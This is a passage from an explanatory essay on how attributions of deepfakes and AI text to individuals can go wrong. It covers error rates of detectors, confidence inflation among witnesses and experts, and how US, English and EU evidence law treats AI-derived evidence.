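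Setting a stricter threshold for naming someone raises precision, the share of named people who are correctly identified. Lermen and colleagues estimated the effect by splitting Reddit users' histories in two and having a system match each user's older comments to the newer ones. They calculated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, a system with a strict threshold would still find at least 9% of the people who could be found, with 90% precision. They conclude that such searches could work even when almost nobody can be found.

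That result needs an FPIR of about one in a million, but the test included only 5,000 people with no match. Even if the system had named nobody for any of them, the true rate could be as high as 740 in a million at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, only about 1% of the names would be right. Lermen and colleagues call the finding a conjecture and warn that the estimates vary widely when π is small. Current models may well reach the 90%, but this evidence doesn't justify telling an accused person that the error rate is one in ten.

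### Combining several findings

An accusation needs all five links in its chain to hold. If they are independent and each is 95% likely, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. One weak link lowers the probability more than several slightly imperfect ones. For example, four links at 99% and one at 60% give 58%.

The multiplication is wrong if the links share a source. If one account log supports both the claim that an account requested the picture and the claim that a certain person was signed in, an error in that log would break both links. If an investigator knows only that each of the five links is 95% likely, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 75%, if no two links ever fail together, to 95%, if they always do.

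Several findings about the same link can strengthen each other, so an investigator multiplies their likelihood ratios. If the girl's phone also contains a half-finished version of the fake, and that is 50 times as likely if she made the fake as if she didn't, her odds rise from 0.90:1 to 45:1, a probability of 98%. This works only if the phone evidence and the tool's match would be unrelated in an innocent person's case. If one innocent explanation could produce both, multiplying exaggerates the case against her.

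In England in 1999, a mistake in multiplying probabilities helped to convict an innocent woman, Sally Clark. Her two baby sons had died suddenly, and the paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that the chance of two such deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of a single death, about 1 in 8,500, which is valid only if the deaths are independent. But brothers share genes and a home, so a family that has lost one baby to an unknown cause is more likely than others to lose a second. The Royal Statistical Society said the 1 in 73 million figure had no statistical basis. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results.

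Detectors can be related in the same way. But in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that two detectors that work on different principles made unrelated mistakes on human writing. They tested 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online was AI-generated. Both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

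Two detectors from the developer Pangram, however, made related errors. On one set of AI-written texts, the commercial version missed 36% of the texts the free version had missed, but only 4% of those the free version had caught. The researchers left the commercial version out of their estimate because including it would "count the same evidence twice".

Tools from different developers can also share a weakness. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system of five image detectors, three of which rely on fine detail that compression removes. The system misclassified 106 of 2,000 images, and those images were much more compressed than the rest. If an investigator runs all five detectors on a screenshot of a screenshot, three of them may fail for the same reason.

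### Testing the tools on real material

A likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it, and developers usually measure those on clean files. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors and general AI models on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated publicly, many as supposed evidence of public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Each of the ten conventional image detectors did worse than its average on eight earlier tests. One detector's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to fakes and genuine photographs, fell from 95% to 61%. Guessing would score 50%.

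Dividing the share of AI pictures each tool flagged by the share of genuine ones gives the likelihood ratio of an "AI" verdict:

| Tool | AI pictures flagged | Genuine photographs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 24 |
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 13 |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1.3 |
| PGC | 15.5% | 14.6% | 1.1 |

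FakeVLM flagged more of the AI pictures than any other tool in the test, but its flags are nearly worthless as evidence because it also flagged half of the genuine photographs. A "real" verdict also has a likelihood ratio. Gemini's is about 0.4, so a picture with an even chance of being AI-generated would still have a 29% chance after Gemini called it real.

Agreement among many tools was no guarantee either. For 37% of the AI pictures, at least three quarters of the 24 tools answered "real".

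The general models relied partly on the text around a picture. When the researchers cropped posts to leave only the picture, the share that GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 62% to 34%. An investigator who has already counted a suspicious caption as evidence should therefore give the model only the picture, so that the caption isn't counted twice.

Text detectors have similar trouble outside the laboratory. Visokay and colleagues set the free Pangram model to flag 1% of human writing in benchmark tests. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. If it catches about 72% of AI text in each case, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 72 in the benchmark, 16 on the English pages and 2.5 on the mixed ones. The commercial version flagged only two of 20,100 old pages.

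Forensic scientists face the same question about human examiners and answer it with black-box studies, which give examiners cases with known answers and count their mistakes without examining how they reached their decisions. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology said that only several independent studies of this kind could establish whether a method that relies on human judgment is valid. One study is not enough because results vary so much. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) lists eleven fingerprint studies with false positive rates from zero to 4.2%, including a large FBI study that found a rate of about 0.1%.

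Part of the difference comes from how researchers treat inconclusive answers. Some studies did not allow them, and others did not report how often examiners gave them. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) counts them as correct. Suppose a tool compares 100 texts with people who did not write them. It correctly rejects 60, wrongly matches two and is inconclusive on 38. Its error rate is 2% if the 38 count as correct, 3.2% if they are left out and 40% if they count as errors. A test report should give the number of correct, wrong and inconclusive answers, so that readers can calculate the rate they need.

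A fair test of an attribution tool would work like the blind checks for examiners. Someone outside the team collects items whose makers are known, including some who are not on the tool's list. They compress, crop and screenshot the items as users would, then slip them into ordinary casework. The team counts right names, wrong names and refusals separately for listed and unlisted makers, and uses the counts to calculate the TPR, FMR and FPIR.

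The test also has to be large. To show with 95% confidence that a tool wrongly matches no more than one innocent person in 1,000, testers need about 3,700 comparisons involving innocent people, with no errors. Compressing 37 pictures in 100 ways each would produce 3,700 comparisons but would not be enough, because errors would tend to cluster among versions of the same picture. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) makes this point about examiners who each judge many items, and shows that dividing the number of mistakes by the number of judgments does not reliably estimate the error rate.

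### Requiring two tools to agree

In Scottish criminal cases, prosecutors must prove each crucial fact with evidence from at least two independent sources. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, cites this rule and tests a similar one for detectors. He used four detectors and OpenAI's watermark reader to check 200 pictures made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 200 genuine photographs.

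| Tools that had to agree | AI pictures caught, of 200 | Genuine photographs flagged, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 196 | 56 |
| At least two | 183 | 4 |
| At least three | 138 | 0 |
| At least four | 34 | 0 |

Requiring a second tool to agree, instead of accepting a positive result from any one tool, cut false alarms from 28% to 2% and missed only 13 of the AI pictures caught under the looser rule. This greatly reduces the risk of someone being accused of faking a genuine photograph.

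Ali notes that zero false alarms in 200 photographs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.83%. The test therefore shows only that the likelihood ratio is above about 38 when three tools agree, and that minimum is lower than the 46 measured when two agree.

He also ran three of the detectors on a larger set, with 2,000 pictures of each kind, and found that they were far from independent. Thirty-three genuine photographs were wrongly flagged by at least two detectors, compared with about 19 expected if their errors were unrelated. Nearly all of these involved the same two detectors, because the third rarely flagged anything. Individually, those two had likelihood ratios of about 5 and 14, which multiply to about 73. The measured ratio when tools agreed was about 42, so multiplying would have overstated the evidence by roughly 70%.

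It is also unclear whether agreement among several detectors is more reliable than one good detector. The commercial detector Hive caught 168 of the 200 AI pictures without a false alarm, and Ali leaves the comparison with a single, stricter detector to later work. The genuine photographs in his test were uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014, so none had the automatic AI touch-ups that a modern phone may apply. Agreement among detectors also supports only the first step in tracing a picture to its creator, which is showing that the picture is synthetic.

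### Evidence with no known error rate

Much of the evidence in a school or workplace inquiry has never been tested this way. A teacher thinks the story sounds like a certain pupil's writing, or an AI model outputs a name with the words "95% confident". Published accuracy figures can also be too high. Ali cites a detector whose developers reported 89.2% accuracy but which scored 75% in an independent test. He could find no independent tests of two other detectors he used.

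Inventing a probability is worse than giving none. In *People v. Collins*, a 1960s robbery trial in California, a prosecutor had a mathematics instructor multiply assumed probabilities for traits such as a beard, a moustache and a partly yellow car, which gave 1 in 12 million. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. The prosecution had given no evidence for the individual probabilities, and it had not shown that the traits were independent, even though many men with beards also have moustaches.

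In theory the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or investigator supplies the prior odds. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) doubts that the division is so neat, and suggests asking what the expert's claim rests on. How often would evidence like this turn up if the accusation were true? How often would it turn up under each innocent explanation? Which of those explanations did the expert consider? A teacher who has never tried to recognise the writing of 20 other pupils cannot answer the second question.

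Investigators can sometimes measure a rate themselves. Suppose a school runs its text-matching tool on the writing of 100 pupils from another town, who could not have made the fake, and none of them matches. The tool's actual false-match rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Even if the tool always catches 90% of makers, the school can rely on a likelihood ratio of only about 25, not the 900 in the brochure. With 1,000 possible makers and no other evidence, the probability that the girl made the fake would be 2.4% after a match. That might justify asking a company to preserve her account records, but not suspending her.

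## Record confidence early and keep it from growing

A school may calculate a probability of 2.4%, but a governor or police officer who hears only that the tool "found a match" may think the matter is settled. Confidence inflation occurs when the stated certainty of an identification grows without new evidence to justify it. Psychologists have studied it most closely in witnesses who pick a suspect from a police line-up.

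### How a hesitant witness becomes certain

Jennifer Thompson, a rape victim in North Carolina, hesitated over a set of police photographs for nearly five minutes before she chose Ronald Cotton, saying "I think this is the guy". She grew surer after the police encouraged her, and at the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson wrote in The New York Times that she had been "completely confident" when she first picked him out. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) uses her case to show that feedback can change a witness's memory of how sure she was.

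In 1998, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed 352 people a security video of a gunman and asked them to pick him out from photographs. He was not in any of them, so every choice was wrong. The experimenter then told some witnesses that they had identified the suspect, told others that the suspect was someone else, and said nothing to the rest. Witnesses who heard that they were right remembered being more certain when they chose. They also remembered a better view of the gunman, although everyone had watched the same video. The comment changed the answers of witnesses who denied its influence as much as those of witnesses who admitted it.

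Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, repeated the test with 253 students, who all picked an innocent person as the man they had seen planting a bomb. Waiting 48 hours before giving the feedback made no difference, though the researchers had expected the delay to protect the students by giving them time to form their own opinion. In an earlier experiment, having witnesses think privately for three minutes about how sure they were, before any feedback, had largely removed the effect. Wells and colleagues think witnesses barely register how sure they feel, so when asked later, they work out an answer from what they have learned since.

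A review of such experiments found that a confirming comment raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation, so the average witness who heard one sounded surer than about five in six of those who heard nothing. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* also found this effect among 134 witnesses to real crimes at a British identification suite. People who watch recorded testimony can normally tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones to some extent, but not when the witnesses have been told that they chose correctly.

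Feedback can raise a witness's confidence even when nobody comments on the choice. In a 2001 experiment, Garrioch and Brimacombe led some of the people running a line-up to believe that the culprit was in a certain position, when he was not in the line-up. Witnesses who chose that position were much more confident than witnesses whose line-up was run by someone with no expectation. Everyone running a line-up had a script and believed they had given no hints, and 95% of the witnesses had noticed none.

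### How far to trust the first answer

Brandon Garrett, an American law professor, looked for early doubts in the first 250 US convictions overturned by DNA testing. Mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to 190 of them, and he obtained trial records for 161 of those. Almost all of these witnesses were certain in court. One was "one hundred and twenty" percent sure, according to The American Prospect. But the records of 91 trials (57%) contained an earlier warning sign.

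*Convicting with confidence* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) lists those signs. In 64 trials, a witness had first picked a different suspect, a person the police knew to be innocent, or nobody. In 34, a witness testified that they had been unsure at first, and in 15, a witness had said they never saw the attacker's face. Some trials had more than one sign.

The 57% figure lost its details as people repeated it. Garrett had called all of these witnesses "uncertain" and then explained what he meant. In 2019 the psychologist John Wixted told a New York jury that in all 91 cases the witness had made it clear they were not confident, but only 34 trials contained such testimony.

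Wixted and Wells argue that a witness's first statement of confidence is very informative if the test is fair. They set five conditions:

- The line-up contains only one suspect.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the line-up does not know who the suspect is.
- The witness states their confidence immediately.

A reanalysis covered experiments designed to be fair, 15 of which used the same confidence scale from 0 to 100. Witnesses who picked the suspect with a confidence of 20 or less were right 63.7% of the time, while those with a confidence of 90 or more were right 97.1% of the time.

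Those experiments generally included the culprit in half of the line-ups. If only one line-up in five included the culprit, a highly confident choice would be right less often, about 89% of the time. Unfair line-ups reduce accuracy more. In one experiment the "innocent suspect" was a slightly altered photograph of the culprit, and highly confident witnesses who picked a suspect were right only about 70% of the time.

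Real investigations can single out an innocent person because of a resemblance. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault he did not commit. Police suspected him because he resembled a sketch made with the victim's help, and she then identified him. Likewise, when a search for the closest writing style produces a name, the examiner who checks it may feel sure at first sight and still be wrong.

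Berkowitz and colleagues think that Wixted and others have overstated how well a witness's initial confidence indicates accuracy. Only four of the 161 identification procedures had been recorded in full, so nobody knows how many of the mistaken witnesses were confident from the start. A witness may also have seen the suspect's face in a newspaper or on Facebook before the "first" test. Witnesses who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident.

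Both sides agree that early hesitation is a serious warning and that certainty in the courtroom is a poor guide to accuracy. The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness Testimony Is Unreliable, or Is It* (2015) reports that Wells and Wixted want juries to consider only the confidence a witness stated at a fair first line-up, if someone recorded it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, the psychologists Mickes, Clark and Gronlund go further and argue that a witness's initial confidence can help a jury even after a flawed test.

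The point everyone agrees on is the most useful one for an inquiry into a fake. If a teacher says that a story "might" be a certain pupil's work, that is weak evidence, and it stays weak even if she is sure a month later. Her first answer is worth recording only if she gives it before she hears the staff room rumours.

### Experts who overstate sound laboratory work

Forensic experts can exaggerate too, even when they have done the test correctly. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, read the trial transcripts of 137 people whom DNA testing later cleared. In 82 of the trials (60%), a prosecution expert gave conclusions that misstated the data or had no data behind them. The testimony came from 72 analysts at 52 laboratories, medical practices or hospitals in 25 states, so the problem was not limited to a few bad experts.

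In one of the trials, an Illinois jury convicted Gary Dotson of rape in 1979. An analyst testified that the semen came from a man with type B blood, that Dotson had type B, and that only 11% of white people did. The analyst did not tell the jury that the woman also had type B blood or that her fluids were mixed into the sample. The type B substances could all have been hers, so the test excluded no men, though the jury had reason to think it excluded 89% of them. The woman later said that she had invented the rape, and DNA testing ruled Dotson out.

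An expert who reports a watermark match without the number of accounts searched leaves out something just as important.

Garrett and Neufeld found that defence lawyers rarely questioned the invalid testimony and rarely had experts of their own. Their cases were all wrongful convictions, mostly for rape and mostly from the 1980s, so they warn that the 60% does not show how common such testimony was in other trials or is now. A later study for the US National Institute of Justice covered 732 cases and 1,391 forensic examinations. It classifies errors in testimony separately from errors in the forensic report, according to Criminal Legal News' *False or Misleading Forensic Evidence Plays Oversized Role in Wrongful Convictions*.

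### From a score to a press statement

An AI attribution can become more certain as it moves through an institution, even if no one lies. No published study appears to follow a confidence score all the way to a charge, so this example is invented. Someone posts a fake recording of a hospital manager insulting patients, with a 150-word message. A security consultant gives the message to a language model and tells it to name the most likely author among the staff. The model names a nurse, with a confidence of 0.3.

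| Handover | What the recipient is told | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant to hospital | "The nurse is the likely author." | The 0.3, the instruction to name someone, and two further runs that named other people |
| Hospital to police | "Our consultant identified the nurse." | The word "likely", and the fact that the consultant used a chatbot |
| Officer to prosecutor | "Analysis identified the nurse as the source of the recording." | The fact that the analysis covered only the message |
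| Prosecutor to court | A charge of making the recording | Any statement of how strong the evidence is |
| Police to press | "We have charged a nurse over a deepfake of her manager." | How the police came to suspect her |

The consultant made the first mistake by turning 0.3 into "likely". Read literally, the figure means the nurse probably did not write the message. The consultant may have thought the hospital wanted an answer and would find a number confusing. The hospital then dropped "likely" because it was summarising, and "identified" sounded to the police like the result of a tested method.

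The officer's mistake is more serious because it changes the accusation. The model had linked the nurse to the message, which anyone who received the recording could have written. If she did write it, she may only have reposted the recording, but she is now accused of making it.

A prosecutor either brings a charge or doesn't, so the decision hides any uncertainty about the evidence unless the case file still contains the original confidence figure. In the Pennsylvania cheerleading case, an officer's opinion of a video became a sworn statement, and the district attorney held a press conference before anyone had tested it.

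The charge also changes how people remember the evidence. Ruth Horry, a psychologist at Swansea University, told The Marshall Project that witnesses come to believe they must have been right, "otherwise, why would the police be prosecuting the suspect?" The consultant may reason the same way after reading about the charge, and testify a year later that the model's output had seemed quite certain.

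### What a model's confidence figure means

Whether a confidence of 0.3 is high or low depends on the model. Desai and colleagues asked each model to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with every author it named. Claude Fable 5.2 tended to be underconfident. On public texts its confidence averaged 17%, but 27% of its answers were right. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. If these figures cover the same texts, as they seem to, only about 7% of its other answers were right. A cautious consultant could therefore discard most of the wrong names by rejecting answers with a confidence below 25%.

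Other models' figures were less useful. Wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence made up 0.3% of all answers from Fable 5.2, 0.4% from Claude Opus 5.5, 3.3% from Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model was the least accurate but had the highest average confidence, so choosing the most confident model would have meant choosing the worst one.

The 0.3% is the share of all answers that were both confident and wrong, but an accused person needs to know what share of the confident answers were wrong. That share would be 3% if Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 80% for one answer in ten, and 30% if it did so for one in a hundred.

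The 87% also cannot be applied to the nurse's case, even if the consultant used Fable 5.2. The public texts were journal reviews, research papers, short stories and Reddit comments, and many of the writers had published a lot that the model could have learned from. In 1,000 answers about such texts, about 250 would have a confidence of 25% or more, and about 218 of those would be right and 32 wrong. If a consultant's 1,000 texts included only a tenth as many by writers the model can recognise, and confident wrong names were as common as before, about 22 confident names would be right and 32 wrong, an accuracy of about 40%.

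The length of the text matters too, since Fable 5.2 did much worse on the shortest stories than on the longest. The question also matters. Desai and colleagues did not limit the model to a list such as a hospital's staff, and a model that must choose from one may express its confidence differently. A consultant who wants to quote an accuracy figure needs one from the same model, with the same prompt, on similar texts by similar people.

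Figures also go out of date quickly. On one set of documents, models' accuracy at telling human prose from AI prose rose from 55% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Fable 5.2. In May 2026, people accused the author of a story in the literary magazine Granta of using AI. Many people mocked the magazine as naive for asking Claude whether AI had written it. The author was later cleared of misconduct and won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues think Granta was only a few months early, because newer models are as good at this as specialised detectors. If so, answers from Claude in May and in November deserve different weight, and a file that lists the source only as "Claude" does not show which one it contains.

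### Keep the first result

Before anyone else reacts, whoever runs a tool or compares two texts should write down what they found, how sure they are and what they doubt, and date it. The experiment with three minutes of private thought suggests that the effort of doing this may itself protect people from the influence of later feedback, though nobody seems to have tested it on forensic examiners.

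For an AI tool, the file should also hold the raw output of every run, including those that named other people, along with the exact prompt and the model's version and settings. It should include the model's explanation, which can show that the evidence for a name is weak. Desai and colleagues sorted Fable 5.2's explanations for 5,000 conference reviews by topic. The model was right less often when it discussed a review's structure or layout, and more often when it discussed references to earlier work. If the only reason for naming the nurse was the message's short paragraphs, the hospital should know that.

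The file should also record the model's answer to a separate question about its familiarity with the person, because Fable 5.2 was almost never right about unfamiliar people.

### Use the same words throughout

Words such as "likely" and "identified" can become stronger because nobody has defined them. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published a guideline in 2015 on how experts should report the strength of evidence. It gives an example of a scale that ties each phrase to a range of likelihood ratios:

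| Likelihood ratio | Support for one explanation over the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong |

At the brochure's figure of 900, the school's tool would provide "moderately strong support". The school's own test could justify a figure of only 25, which corresponds to "moderate support". No phrase on the scale applies to the nurse's case, because nobody has measured how often the model names innocent hospital staff. The consultant should say that the strength of the evidence is unknown.

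Police forces also have to choose how to record a witness's confidence. Garrett (2020), in *Judging Eyewitness Evidence*, explains that most use the witness's own words because they fear that courts would misunderstand numbers. More recent advice favours fixed scales of words or numbers, according to Arndorfer and Charman (2022), in *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*. Fixed phrases suit attribution claims because anyone can see when "moderate" has been changed to "strong".

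But ordinary readers often misunderstand these phrases. In 2013 Kristy Martire and colleagues gave 494 people a summary of a theft trial with expert evidence of low, moderate or high strength, expressed in words or numbers. People changed their minds much less than the likelihood ratios justified. Those who read that the evidence weakly supported guilt tended to become less convinced that the defendant was guilty, especially when the expert used words. They may have taken "weak support" to mean that the prosecution had a weak case. In a follow-up, numbers came closest to conveying what the expert meant.

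People also misunderstand numbers. William Thompson and Eryn Newman tested 541 people in 2015, using DNA and shoe-print evidence. The strength of the shoe-print evidence affected verdicts when experts said how often a print would match by chance, but had no clear effect when they used likelihood ratios or phrases from a scale. Many participants also committed the prosecutor's fallacy.

The phrases make that last mistake easy to make. "Moderately strong support" sounds like a fairly high probability of guilt, but in the school with 1,000 pupils, the girl was still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty after a match with a likelihood ratio of 900. A report should therefore give the phrase and the number, then say what they mean for the case, such as "We would expect the tool to match about one innocent pupil in this school."

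People also need to know why the first statement matters more than later ones. Garrett describes a study in which mock jurors watched a witness who was certain in court but admitted having been unsure at the line-up. When a judge explained that memory does not improve with time and that the line-up gave the best information, the jurors were half as likely to convict. Telling jurors to ignore the witness's courtroom certainty, without explaining why, made no meaningful difference.

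### Upgrade a claim only for new evidence

Everyone who passes on a finding should copy its original wording. Anyone who wants to use a stronger phrase should have to name the new evidence, give its date and explain why it is independent of the old. If the AI company's records show that the nurse's account requested the recording, the police have a good reason to make a stronger claim about who made it, but the records are little evidence of who wrote the message.

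Repeating the first finding, for example by running the same model again, does not justify higher confidence. Neither does an arrest or a charge, because the police based those decisions on the original finding. If the consultant has grown more certain but the evidence has not changed, the report should keep the first confidence figure.

Lowering confidence should be easier than raising it. If another run gives a different name, the consultant should record that at once and tell everyone who received the earlier result, since the hospital and the police will otherwise go on using it. The first statement stays in the file with the correction beside it.

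## Let the accused and the court test the claim

A wrongly accused person can rarely prove that they never made something. They usually clear themselves by finding the mistake in the claim, and for that they need the material behind it. The nurse could show how weak the case against her was if she had the 0.3, the prompt and the runs that named other people, but the consultant who holds them works for the hospital.

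| What the accused needs | Errors that stay hidden without it |
|---|---|
| The original file and every copy that anyone examined | The tool examined a damaged or forged copy, or the picture is real |
| The tool's version, settings and prompt | Someone loosened the threshold, or told a model to name somebody |
| The full candidate list, with scores and the number of people searched | Others fitted nearly as well, or the accused was fourth on the list |
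| Raw logs from the AI company, platform and internet provider | A mistyped username, a wrong time zone, or a sign-in from a stranger's device |
| Error rates and how the testers measured them | The tool matches many innocent people, or nobody has tested it on files like this one |
| An independent expert | Technical mistakes that the accused and their lawyer can't recognise |

An expert needs the file itself, not a printout, to check a signature or look for a second round of compression. The accused also needs to know how many people the tool searched, because even a match on 29 of 32 bits is weak evidence when the tool has searched a million accounts.

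Some of this material disappears quickly. AI companies delete conversations and withdraw old models, and once a model is withdrawn, nobody can repeat the run that produced a name. The accused should therefore ask for it all to be preserved at once, even before finding a lawyer.

The expert should reach a view before reading the accuser's report, unlike the examiner whom the court appointed in the Mayfield case.

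### What US courts require

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever calls an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably. An expert who relies on an AI tool has to show that the tool meets this standard. Many judges did not enforce the rule and left reliability for the jury to weigh, so a 2023 amendment made clear that the judge decides first.

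A witness who is not an expert may avoid the test. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, identifies the same gap. Its example is a face recognition result presented by someone who only "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

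The committee's answer was a new Rule 707, which would apply the Rule 702 tests to AI output offered without an expert. Its latest draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. The draft would also require advance notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond. An explanatory note suggests what judges should ask:

- What records does the system keep, and what does it delete?
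- Can anyone reproduce the result?
- Has anyone tested the system in circumstances like those of the case?
- Can the opposing side and independent evaluators get access to it?

If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude that answer, unless validation studies or similar evidence show a low error rate. The chatbot's identification of the nurse would almost certainly fail this test.

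But Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), published in August, includes changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not Rule 707. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the rule's earliest possible effective date more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

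Opponents of the rule say there is no problem to solve yet. One of them searched for cases in which someone had offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and had found none by January 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026). But the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence without experts is already appearing, especially in criminal cases. The two sides may disagree partly because they are looking in different places, since an AI result that leads to an arrest and a guilty plea will not appear in published rulings on evidence.

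Others feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI output in place of experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) could also help a defendant. In that case, one analyst had carried out a drug test and another had presented the results in court. The Court held that prosecutors violate the right to confront witnesses if their expert supports an opinion by telling the jury what an absent analyst reported. If a company's analyst searched the accounts for a match and wrote a report for the police, prosecutors may therefore have to call that analyst, and the defence could then ask about the threshold.

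The committee has also drafted a rule for evidence that may itself be a deepfake. Suppose prosecutors have a screenshot of a chat in which a boy seems to admit making a fake, and he says someone forged it. He would first have to produce evidence of forgery, which may be hard if he has only a printout. Prosecutors would then have to show that the screenshot was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee is keeping this rule in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported dealing with deepfake issues.

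### The English presumption and the Post Office

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 1999, Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that it was. Parliament then repealed Section 69, and the common law presumption replaced it.

Over the same period the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in branches run by sub-postmasters. Horizon showed losses that had not happened. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the system.

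Each of them could in theory have rebutted the presumption, but they had neither the computing knowledge nor the forensic accounting skills to find the faults, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did have a computer expert at her trial in 2010, but he received only limited data about Horizon. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew about the faults. In 2013, a lawyer advising the Post Office had learned of an instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults.

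The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. New Law Journal reports that the Ministry of Justice blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. If so, abolishing the presumption would not protect people unless they could also obtain the records.

In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed replacing the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. If someone reasonably challenged such evidence, the court would have had to be satisfied that it was reliable. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's account of a letter from the minister, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must meet formal test protocols. He remarked that criminal justice still functioned in such countries. Hansard also records Baroness Kidron asking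 how an accused person could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The sponsors withdrew the amendment after the government offered to change court procedure instead.

The procedural change is narrower. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), record that it approved draft changes to the rules on hearsay from computer systems, for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee warned of potentially severe consequences if prosecutors had to prove in every case that the computer worked. That worry is reasonable for text messages, which appear in a huge number of trials, but it is a weak reason to presume that a program can name an author. The committee's June 2026 rules left the hearsay part unchanged, and the presumption remains.

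The presumption is a poor fit for attribution tools because a tool can work correctly and still name the wrong person. A watermark search that tolerates seven wrong bits is working as designed when it matches 1,050 innocent accounts. Probable Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, calls the presumption outdated for systems that give probabilities. It wants prosecutors to have to prove that a tool is reliable, and courts to treat the tool's errors as evidence that may help the defence.

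English courts can exclude unreliable expert evidence under the common law. But prosecutors often start with a short summary of the expert's conclusions and provide the full report later if the defence disputes them. A defendant who reads only that "the account matched" may not know what to dispute.

### What the EU has postponed

The EU's AI Act will impose extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that police use to identify people by their faces or to evaluate the reliability of evidence. Developers will have to state how accurate such a system is and design it to log its operation automatically. Police will have to assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. They will not be allowed to make a decision that harms someone based solely on a face search of recorded footage.

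It is unclear how many attribution tools these duties will cover. The European Commission's 2021 draft listed police deepfake detectors as high-risk, but the final law dropped that entry, so a detector would be covered only if it counted as a tool for evaluating evidence. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. The Act also lets national law decide what evidence a court may hear.

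### Face recognition leads that became arrests

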